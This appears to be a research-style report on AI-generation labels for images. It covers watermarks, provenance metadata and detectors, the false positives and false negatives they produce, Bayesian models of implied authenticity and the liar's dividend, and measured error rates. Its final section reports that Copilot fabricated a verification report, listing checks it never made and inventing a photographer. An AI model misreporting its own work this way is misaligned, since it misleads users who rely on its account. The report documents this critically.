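# Wrong and Missing AI Labels on Images and Their Effect on Trust in Authentic Photographs and News Outlets

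## How images get AI labels and the two ways the labels go wrong

An AI label is a notice that a platform or publisher shows with an image to tell viewers that AI made or altered it. Labels spread as image generators began to produce pictures that are hard to tell from photographs, and lawmakers have since made some labels compulsory. A label describes only the origin of an image. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study of how social media users respond to labels, that a label does not show whether the content reflects reality. For example, a synthetic image can illustrate a true story, and a real photograph can carry a false caption.

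Labels go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when a label or some other public verdict presents an authentic photograph as AI-generated. An authentic photograph is an image that a camera recorded and that nobody has edited in a way that changes what it shows. A false negative occurs when a synthetic image, one that an AI model generated wholly or mainly, carries no label or passes as authentic.

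| | Flagged as AI-generated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic photograph** | False positive | Correct: no flag needed |
| **Synthetic image** | Correct: flag deserved | False negative |

Viewers can't tell from a missing label whether an image is authentic. Most authentic photographs carry no label, so an unlabelled picture may be a photograph or a synthetic image that every check missed. A false positive discredits whoever took or published a real picture, while a false negative deceives the audience and later embarrasses any news outlet that ran the image. The evidence on how much each error reduces credibility is uneven.

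### Four routes to a label

The simplest method is for uploaders to disclose AI use themselves, usually with a switch in the upload form, and for the platform to then label the post. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that most platforms rely on users for labelling, though platforms usually label the output of their own AI tools automatically. An image can go unlabelled because someone posting a fake to deceive has good reason to leave the switch off, or because an honest user forgets the switch or doesn't know it exists. A false positive can also occur if a cautious photographer declares light AI retouching and the platform has only one label for both editing and generation.

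Provenance metadata lets platforms label AI images without relying on the uploader's honesty. An image generator, editing program or camera writes a record of the tool, the time and the edits into the file, and signs it cryptographically so that software can later detect tampering. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it and also known as Content Credentials. When someone uploads the file, the platform's software looks for the record, checks the signature and adds a label if the record lists an AI step. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to certify real photographs, so the presence of a record is not in itself a sign of AI. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance* documentation, the company's checking service returns "detected" only if the signed record is valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and includes an AI-generation action. It returns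 "not detected" if the record is missing, broken or from another company.

The record is stored separately from the pixels, so it is easily lost. A screenshot, for example, copies only the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploading, downloading, resizing or changing the format of a file can also remove the record. A synthetic image that has been through any of these may reach a platform with nothing left to trigger a label. With this method, a false positive occurs when the record survives and lists a minor AI edit, and the platform treats the image as AI-generated, as happened with Meta's "Made with AI" label.

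An AI tool adds a watermark by changing an image's pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but that matching software can detect. The software reports only whether it found the pattern. The best-known system is SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023. OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT and its other tools in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, because metadata carries more detail but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Since September 2026, anyone has been able to upload an image to SynthID.com to check it for Google's or OpenAI's watermark.

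False negatives on this route have three sources. The simplest is a tool that adds no watermark, or adds one that the checker cannot read. Meta has its own system, Content Seal, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also has its own marks. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed the companies' public checkers after the summer of 2026 and described each as working mainly on its own company's output (EBU, 2026). Coverage can also have gaps within one company. OpenAI excludes some older image models that it is about to retire, and coverage of its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies.

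AI images can also go undetected when their pixels are damaged. The EBU reviewers photographed a screen showing a Google AI image, and SynthID's checker missed it. They also cite a Reuters analysis of July 2026 in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

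Finally, an edit can be too small to mark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour of a small flower in the background of a photograph. This gap matters little for trust in news, but the other two matter a good deal and are why OpenAI tells users to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the image.

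The last route, detection, needs no cooperation from the maker of the image. A detector is software, usually a machine-learning model, that estimates from the pixels how likely it is that AI generated an image. Developers train it on real and synthetic images until it picks up statistical traces that generators leave. Someone then has to choose a threshold score above which an image is labeled AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic images but also mislabels more real photographs.

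Detectors therefore make both errors, at rates that vary widely between tests. A new generator may leave traces that were not in the training data, so detectors miss its images. Compression can cause both errors, because it removes the fine detail that contains the traces and adds regular patterns that detectors can mistake for them. Detectors can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. In December 2026, images of President Trump kissing a woman on a golf course circulated on Threads, X and Instagram. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that the detector ZeroGPT rated one "93% real" and that a second detector also passed it, with "high" confidence. SynthID.com found OpenAI's watermark in the images. The watermark check deserves more weight than the two scores because it looked for a specific signal that OpenAI's tools add, while the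 detectors were estimating.

### The legal duty to label

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in machine-readable form, and professional users who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU duties do not cover platforms that only distribute other people's images, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage them to preserve the marks. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require both AI providers and content-sharing platforms to label AI-generated images.

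The European rules should reduce the number of generators that add no mark, but they do much less about marks that are lost before the image reaches the viewer. Article 50 also does not require a private person who posts a synthetic image for non-professional purposes to disclose that it is synthetic.

### Labels and informal flags

Many public verdicts on images come from users rather than platforms or publishers. A user might post a screenshot of a detector score, circle a strange-looking hand, or ask a chatbot and paste the answer. An "AI flag" is any public verdict that an image is AI-generated, whether it is a label or one of these informal verdicts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no clear evidence that social media platforms run pixel detectors, although several websites offer them to the public. Scores from those sites mostly enter public argument as informal flags.

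Chatbot answers need particular care because they look like the results of a technical check but may be only partly based on one. Google's page on SynthID directs people who want to check an image to its chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept (2026) found this when its reporters tried to check an altered arrest photograph that the White House had posted. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and will also "use its own reasoning". When both go into one paragraph, a user cannot easily tell the watermark result from Gemini's reasoning. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) tested Gemini with a robot picture it had generated, a phone photograph of a human fact-checker and a short video of each. Lead Stories asked about a SynthID watermark each time and found that Gemini confused the results when the files were in the same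 chat.

Amateurs were checking images for signs of fakery before any of these tools existed. People look for objects that seem wrong and treat them as proof of AI. This sometimes catches real discrepancies, but authentic photographs also contain plenty of odd-looking things.

X's Community Notes fall somewhere between a label and an informal flag. Users write them, but X displays them under the post, where they look much like a notice from the platform.

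Most cases in the news involve informal accusations that an image is AI-generated, often from strangers or political opponents, while most experiments test a label in a fixed place under a post. A label carries the platform's authority and usually appears once, but an accusation may come from someone with an obvious motive and be repeated across hundreds of replies. An effect measured for labels may therefore be too large or too small for accusations, and there is no general way to convert one into the other.

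### Real photographs edited with AI

The two-by-two table classifies every image as either authentic or synthetic, but many images are now photographs with small repairs made using an AI tool. The label "AI was used" is accurate for these photographs, while "AI-generated" is not. A check that returns only "detected" or "not detected" cannot show this difference.

On 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph on X of himself watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game with his father. Users ran it through SynthID.com and OpenAI's verification tool, and both flagged it. A Community Note followed: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool" (Novak, 2026, *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*). The next day Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room, and he posted a version with plain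 white boxes over them instead. He added, "And yes the vent is really like that," presumably because someone had taken an odd-looking vent for a sign of AI.

Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) tested both versions of the photo with OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID watermark in the first but not the second. Hive, a commercial detector, also rated the second unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Neither result is conclusive alone, since a missing watermark proves little and detectors make mistakes. Khanna was able to produce an unmarked picture of the same scene within a day, which is stronger evidence.

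The AI had changed slightly more than Khanna described. *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note* (Marsden, 2026) quotes an earlier reply in which he mentioned blurring one family picture. Novak compared the two versions and found two blurred pictures and a third missing from the wall. The photograph still shows a man watching football with his father, so it was authentic in the sense defined above, and the Community Note was a false positive.

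The watermark was correct, because an OpenAI tool had processed the file. Novak explains that a chatbot may watermark the entire image however small the requested change. The mistake was to conclude that the tool had generated the image. OpenAI warns against this on its help page, which states that a signal does not show whether, or to what extent, its tools generated or edited the content. But OpenAI has worded the results less carefully. When it introduced the checking tool in May 2026, its illustration showed a result confirming that an image "was generated with OpenAI tools", so a user could repeat that phrase in a Community Note without being reckless.

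Under the European Commission's guidelines on European law, an image needs a machine-readable mark if removing or inserting an object changes its meaning and substance. Minor edits such as blurring faces, removing dust spots and adjusting colour do not require one. The guidelines are stricter about journalistic images, because substantial AI editing of background details, beyond standard editorial practice, may damage people's perception of an image's authenticity and so bring it closer to a deepfake. The guidelines are not binding and set only a minimum, so a company can still watermark every output, as OpenAI's tool did with Khanna's blurred frames.

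The same watermark can also be evidence of a fake. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* examines a picture of a supposed on-pitch tribute to the victims of an attack on a school. The picture carried OpenAI's watermark, but the British fact-checkers also compared it with photographs of Iran's matches that year, and neither the kit nor the scene matched. That comparison distinguishes this case from Khanna's, which the watermark alone could not do.

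A harder case arose a few weeks before Khanna's. On 3 November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted a picture from an election-night party in Michigan and remarked on the designer clothes and bags she had seen there. SynthID.com found a watermark. Reingold answered that she had only used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" a photograph of a real woman. Both edits are on the European Commission's list of harmless edits. But Novak reports that a Vanity Fair journalist had noticed that the Chanel bag did not match the styles the brand had sold and that the straps of the Valentino shoes had holes the real ones lack. This suggests that ChatGPT had redrawn some of the detail. Those details were Reingold's evidence for her remark, whereas the altered parts of Khanna's picture had nothing to do with his claim. Reingold may well have photographed a real woman in real Valentino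 shoes, but the picture she published no longer proved it.

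## What probability and theories of trust predict

People who doubted the Khanna and Reingold pictures could compare two versions, look closely at a shoe strap or read the owner's reply, but someone scrolling through a feed usually sees only an image, with or without a label. How far that person should believe the label, or rely on its absence, depends on three numbers: the share of all images in the feed that are synthetic (the base rate, p), the share of synthetic images that are labeled (s), and the share of authentic photographs that are mistakenly labeled (f).

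### How often labels and missing labels mislead

Among all images, a fraction ps are synthetic and carry a label, and a fraction (1 − p)f are authentic and carry one. The chance that a labelled image is really an authentic photograph is therefore:

P(authentic given label) = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ps]

The unlabelled images consist of a fraction p(1 − s) that are synthetic and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) that are authentic, so:

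P(synthetic given no label) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Both formulas apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images, of which 10% are synthetic, and the platform labels 90% of the synthetic images and 5% of the authentic photographs. It labels 90 of the 100 synthetic images and 45 of the 900 photographs. A third of the 135 labelled images are therefore authentic, even though the platform mislabels only 5% of photographs. Of the 865 unlabelled images, 10 are synthetic. The table compares this case with two others. All the numbers are illustrative.

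| Base rate (p) | Synthetic images labelled (s) | Authentic photographs labelled (f) | Labelled images that are authentic | Unlabelled images that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 45 of 135 (33%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 9 of 39 (23%) | 70 of 961 (7.3%) |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 25 of 475 (5.3%) | 50 of 525 (9.5%) |

The middle row represents a cautious platform that adds a label only when it has strong evidence. It mislabels 9 photographs instead of 45, but it misses 70 synthetic images instead of 10. Nearly a quarter of its labels are still wrong, because it adds far fewer correct labels too. The bottom row uses the same error rates as the top row, but half the images in the feed are synthetic. About 95% of the labels are correct, and missed synthetic images outnumber mislabelled photographs by two to one.

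False positives outnumber missed synthetic images when (1 − p)f is larger than p(1 − s). With s at 90% and f at 5%, this holds until synthetic images make up a third of the feed. Under the cautious policy, it holds only until they make up about 1.4%. Tests of a detector can measure s and f, but those two rates alone are not enough to calculate how many labels in a particular feed are wrong.

A single value of s can also hide a difference between hoaxes and other synthetic images, which matters for news. People who post fakes to deceive avoid disclosure, so a platform might label 90% of all synthetic images and still miss most of the hoaxes.

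### Implied authenticity

With a base rate of 10%, a viewer who knows nothing else should give any image a 90% chance of being authentic. A missing label should raise that to 98.8% on the platform in the top row, but only to 92.7% on the cautious one. Implied authenticity is the inference that an unlabelled image must be real because other images carry labels. This inference is partly sound, and its strength depends mostly on s. Viewers trust unlabelled images too much when they assume that a platform catches more AI images than it does.

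The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) pointed out that fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, so a headline without a warning may be unchecked, or it may have been checked and found true. Readers who give some weight to the second possibility will believe the headline a little more than they would if no warnings existed.

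A small example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers correctly assess 20 of them, 10 true and 10 false. If they put warnings on the 10 false headlines, 50 true and 40 false ones remain untagged, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to 56%. If they also tag the 10 true headlines as true, 40 true and 40 false ones remain untagged, and the chance returns to 50%. The Bayesian model that Pennycook and colleagues built shows more generally that warnings alone raise belief in untagged headlines and that adding "true" tags removes the increase.

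They tested the first result in 2017 on 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines shown as Facebook posts. A control group saw no warnings. For everyone else, six of the false headlines carried the line "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had begun using after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of tagged headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of untagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. The rise was about a third the size of the fall. Both effects were small, possibly because many participants overlooked the warning or did not understand it.

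The second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political posts, used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to miss. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline:

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

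The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicted, and even slightly reversed it. Answers to a follow-up question support the explanation. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% when both stamps were used.

Untagged headlines did deserve more belief on average in the first experiment, because 12 of the 18 were true, compared with half of all the headlines. But readers also believed the untagged false headlines more, so whether warnings reduce belief in falsehoods overall depends on how many falsehoods get one. If the effects stay the same size as coverage changes, fact-checkers need to tag about a quarter of false headlines for the drop in belief in tagged ones to offset the rise in belief in untagged ones, based on the first experiment's ratings. For sharing, the equivalent threshold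 in the second experiment is about a third. Pennycook and colleagues add that the implied truth effect may be smaller where people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

AI labels on images could produce the same spillover. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports a spillover about a fifth as large as the labels' direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports one, but *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence for it.

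### The liar's dividend

Missed fakes can also give people a reason to doubt authentic photographs. In *Deep Fakes*, an article about realistic fake audio and video, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) called one result of this doubt the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a genuine recording, for example, can dismiss it as a fake. Most of the harms in the article occur when people believe a fake, but this one occurs when they doubt something genuine. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", because the excuse becomes more plausible as people learn how convincing fakes can be.

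Chesney and Citron expected two existing tendencies to strengthen the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Many people already distrusted the news, and "fake news" had become a ready reply to damaging facts. People also tend to accept information that suits them, and the existence of deepfakes gives them an excuse to reject the rest. Chesney and Citron also warned that news organisations might hold back real and disturbing footage for fear that it was fake, so genuine evidence would lose its effect before the public saw it.

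Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, quantify the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording that has passed a detector is synthetic. This is the second formula above, applied to recordings. With a detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, the dividend is about 3% when one recording in ten is synthetic and 12% when three in ten are. However, the doubt that helps a liar depends on how common the audience thinks fakes are, which may be far from the true figure. With the labelling in the top row of the first table, a viewer who believes that half of all images are synthetic, when the true share is a tenth, will give an unlabelled photograph a 9.5% chance of being fake instead of 1.2%.

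A false positive helps a liar discredit an authentic photograph far more than the general knowledge that fakes exist does. On the same platform, two-thirds of labelled images are synthetic, and viewers cannot tell from the label that the photograph is not one of them.

Signing authentic recordings when the camera makes them is the obvious remedy, and Darapaneni and colleagues include it in their formula. If c is the share of genuine recordings that carry signed provenance metadata, which they assume nobody can forge, the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine after passing the detector is:

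(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

A liar then cannot credibly deny a signed recording, but unsigned recordings become more suspect because a genuine one would probably have been signed. If three in ten recordings are synthetic and a detector catches 90% of those, an unsigned recording that passes the detector has a 96% chance of being genuine when nobody signs. That chance falls to 69% when nine in ten genuine recordings are signed. Darapaneni and colleagues welcome this added suspicion as an incentive to sign, but it disadvantages bystanders whose old phones cannot sign recordings and photographers whose metadata a website has stripped out. The "TRUE" stamps similarly made people less willing to share true headlines that lacked one.

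Some philosophers think these worries are exaggerated. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that deepfakes are much less alarming once we recognise the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings, and that the long history of photographic manipulation offers precedents. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, draws on research into animal signals, where deception is common, to argue that deepfakes could pose a negligible threat to knowledge even if they make people more likely to believe in events that never happened. These arguments are stronger for pictures from a known source with a reputation to lose than for anonymous posts.

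### Trust in a news outlet

A reader who cannot check a picture can still consider who published it, and an outlet's record is evidence of how carefully it checks its pictures. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reader is 90% sure an outlet is careful. Suppose also that in any year a careful outlet has a 1% chance of being found to have published a synthetic image as a photograph, and a careless outlet has a 20% chance.

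The probability that the outlet is careful and suffers an exposure is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability that it is careless and suffers one is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020. After one exposure, the reader's confidence that the outlet is careful should fall from 90% to 0.009 / 0.029, or about 31%. The drop is large because careful outlets rarely make this mistake.

Suppose people also accuse outlets of using AI when the photographs are authentic, and the reader cannot tell these false accusations from real exposures. If the false accusations add 10 percentage points to both chances, a careful outlet has an 11% chance of being accused each year and a careless one has a 30% chance. One accusation then lowers the reader's confidence that the outlet is careful only to 0.099 / 0.129, or about 77%.

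This hurts careful outlets, which now face an accusation eleven times as often and lose 13 points of confidence each time, usually when they have done nothing wrong. It also protects careless outlets, which lose the same 13 points when caught publishing a fake, instead of 59.

False accusations make it much harder for the reader to tell a careful outlet from a careless one. Without them, the reader's average confidence after one year is 91% if the outlet is careful and 80% if it is careless. With them, the figures are 90% and 87%. These averages include years with and without an accusation, because confidence rises slightly in a year without one. An accusation in each of three successive years lowers confidence to about 31%, the same level as one undeniable exposure. An outlet can avoid most of this damage if it can quickly prove that a photograph is authentic, because readers can then ignore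 the accusation.

### Predictions, and where readers may depart from them

If viewers cannot tell synthetic images from photographs by looking, a wrong label should reduce belief in an authentic photograph about as much as a correct label reduces belief in a convincing fake. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and synthetic faces and found no clear difference between responses to the two. They concluded that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. However, wrongly labeled faces produced a stronger signal of re-evaluation than unlabeled faces, so some viewers may have sensed that something was wrong. A label's effect also depends on what people expect to see. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described by Mitrevska and colleagues,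 calling an Airbnb profile AI-written reduced trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

Labelling should increase trust in unlabelled images more when viewers think the platform catches most synthetic images, and less if the platform also labels authentic ones. Viewers may also take a missing label as evidence that the accompanying story is true, although in the formulas it is evidence only about the image's origin. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

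Denials of genuine evidence should work best on people who think fakes are common. Darapaneni and colleagues doubt that most voters update their beliefs as the paper's formula assumes, and suggest that the main harm is to give people permission to disbelieve what is genuine. If so, a politician's denial would work mainly on their own supporters. Evidence from Pennycook and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for headlines. Warnings reduced belief in a false headline about twice as much when it suited the participant's politics as when it did not.

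The model predicts that a single accusation will reduce trust in an outlet less where false accusations are common, and that prompt proof of authenticity will restore most of the lost trust. Both predictions assume that readers care only about how careful an outlet is. Some readers may dislike AI pictures even when the outlet discloses them, and others may never learn that an accusation was false. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that readers who thought a news photograph was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 points lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Readers may also blame the whole press for one outlet's mistake, in which case careful outlets would lose trust because of fakes published by others.

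## How often each error occurs in tests of detectors and platforms

The earlier calculations used invented values for f, the share of authentic photographs flagged, and s, the share of synthetic images flagged. Tests can provide measured values for both. Researchers and journalists estimate f by running photographs of known origin through detectors and chatbots. They estimate s by doing the same with synthetic images, or by posting them on social media and checking whether the platform labels them. Published values of f range from zero to 98%, depending on the tool and the photographs.

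### Commercial detectors and the Iran war

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five commercial detectors on news images in late April and early May 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It chose 15 authentic images of the US–Iran war from sources including Reuters, the Associated Press, The New York Times and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make a lightly edited and a heavily edited version of each. The testers asked the chatbot to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background for the light edit, and to change the meaning for the heavy edit, such as by adding a missile hitting a ship or smoke over a nuclear site. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as a judgment that the image was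 AI.

| Detector | Authentic images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The detectors flagged authentic images in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13.3%. ScamAI produced six of the ten errors, although it advertises 95.3% accuracy on its website.

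Fifteen images are too few to give a precise error rate for any one tool. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would judge all 15 correctly about one time in twenty, so Hive and Sightengine, which flagged none, could have a true rate of nearly 20%. ScamAI's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

Hive and Sightengine, the two detectors with no false positives, also missed the most heavily edited images. A high threshold for flagging images would produce this pattern. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images, but that does not explain why it missed ten of the heavily edited ones. Hive missed fewer, though its published figures are inconsistent: the text gives nine detections but a rate of 73.33%, which would be 11. AI or Not did well on both authentic and heavily edited images,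 so the trade-off between false positives and missed edits is not the same for every tool.

The detectors flagged 47 of the 75 lightly edited images. Whether these are errors depends on what the verdict is supposed to mean, as it did with Khanna's photograph. ScamAI's co-founder said the company counts any AI filter as manipulation. But a reader who sees "AI-generated" under a brightened photograph of a real event will probably conclude that the event did not happen. Blachez and colleagues note that users are not told how much editing leads to an AI verdict.

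At least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Anyone who wants to discredit a photograph can therefore try several tools and post only the score that suits them. ScamAI alone flagged six of the 15 authentic images, so an accuser with access to all five tools could have found one that called the image AI-generated for at least 40% of them.

Requiring detectors to agree reduces false positives but can miss more fakes. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test on 400 images, half of them synthetic. The false-positive rate was 28% when any one detector could flag an image, 2% when two had to agree, and zero when three did. When the two least similar detectors both had to flag an image, they caught only 15 of the 200 synthetic ones.

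### Compression, blur and resharing

ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed the company's false positives on resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur. He said news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. If he is right, false positives will be especially common among conflict photographs, whose authenticity is particularly important.

Mild blur can make detectors flag real photographs as AI-generated. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested detectors that look for traces of the autoencoder, the part of many image generators that turns a compressed code into pixels. An autoencoder also smooths an image slightly, so a detector can learn to treat any soft picture as synthetic. Pandey set the detectors to flag 5% of ordinary photographs, then mildly blurred real photographs and saved them again as JPEG files. The detectors flagged 13% to 40% of these. Adding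 blurred real photographs to the training data brought the rate back to about 5%, so developers can prevent this error if they anticipate it.

The evidence on compression is less clear. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, with 66 false positives and 40 missed fakes. The misjudged images were significantly more compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36 for the rest. But this comparison combines both kinds of error, so it does not show that compression makes real photographs look synthetic.

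A much larger test suggests that the reverse usually happens. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 synthetic images and 10,000 real ones, 6,000 of which came from news photography sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC. They sent every image between two and six times through services that compress pictures, such as WhatsApp, Facebook, X and Telegram. They also made a third set by printing the images or showing them on a screen, then scanning or photographing the result.

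Sharing images reduced false positives for 12 of the 17 detectors tested. Among the other five, the largest increase was 4.6 percentage points. The main harm was that detectors missed more fakes. A detector called SAFE flagged almost no images after they were shared. Its detection rate for synthetic images fell from 98% to 1%, and its false positive rate fell from 12% to 1%.

Photographing or scanning the images was riskier for authentic pictures. False positives rose from 7.5% to 26% for the detector Fusing and from 7% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of ten chatbot models tested. But ten of the 17 detectors flagged fewer real images after this treatment. Poor image quality therefore makes detectors less reliable, but whether they miss more AI images or flag more real ones depends on the detector. The public may get worse results than these, because Li and colleagues first trained nearly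 all the detectors on part of their own collection.

### Fakes that had already circulated

Most test collections contain synthetic images that researchers generated themselves or took from sites where people share AI art. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them documented by fact-checkers and news sites, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects, mainly from news organisations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models on these images: ten ordinary detectors, six language models that their developers had adapted to detect fakes and explain the verdict, and eight general models of the kind used in chatbots.

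| Type of model | Genuine photographs flagged: average (range) | AI images caught: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detectors | 11.6% (1.7–26.5%) | 27.6% (15.5–37.7%) |
| Adapted language models | 17.8% (3.1–49.5%) | 38.7% (24.7–66.5%) |
| General chatbot models | 5.6% (1.4–16.6%) | 51.9% (37.2–61.5%) |

The ordinary detectors missed almost three-quarters of the AI images. All ten caught a smaller share of fakes than their average in eight other collections, with drops of 21 to 70 percentage points. False positives did not worsen in the same way, and five of the ten flagged a smaller share of photographs than their average elsewhere. The additional errors on real hoaxes were therefore mostly false negatives.

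Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of these pairs most models accepted both versions as real. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No model both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

These miss rates may be somewhat high for synthetic images as a whole, because an image usually entered the collection only if it was plausible enough for someone to investigate. Plausible fakes are, however, the ones that matter for news.

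### Chatbots as image checkers

The general chatbot models did better than the detectors in this comparison, partly because they could use general knowledge. For example, Kimi K3 labeled a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as AI-generated, and its explanation mentioned that the sign survived the wildfire and that the letters and flames looked odd. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall balance, flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs and catching 60% of the AI images.

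Some of this success came from clues outside the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping reduced the chatbot models' detection rate by an average of 12.8 percentage points, and by 45 points where it removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. Yu and colleagues also warn that a model may already have encountered some of the fakes. Neither advantage is likely to help much with a new, uncaptioned image from breaking news.

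*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 5.2% false positives and 16.5% false negatives on 340 images, half of them AI-generated. These rates can easily mislead because they are shares of all 340 images. The model wrongly flagged about 10% of the images that were not AI-generated and missed about a third of those that were.

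Earlier chatbots performed worse on press photographs. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten authentic pictures by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers correctly gave the location, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and the worst, ChatGPT running o4-mini-high, did so for six of the ten. Some chatbots called a downloaded photograph AI-generated but accepted a screenshot of it, or the other way round, so six in ten photographs isn't quite a 60% error rate per answer.

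The explanations were often as bad as the verdicts. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated on the grounds that it had found no copy in the news media, where such a striking scene would have appeared if it were real. Microsoft's Copilot produced a full but fabricated report on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. The report listed checks Copilot had never made and concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the photograph in Moscow. Either answer would have looked like a documented investigation if a user had pasted it under a news photograph.

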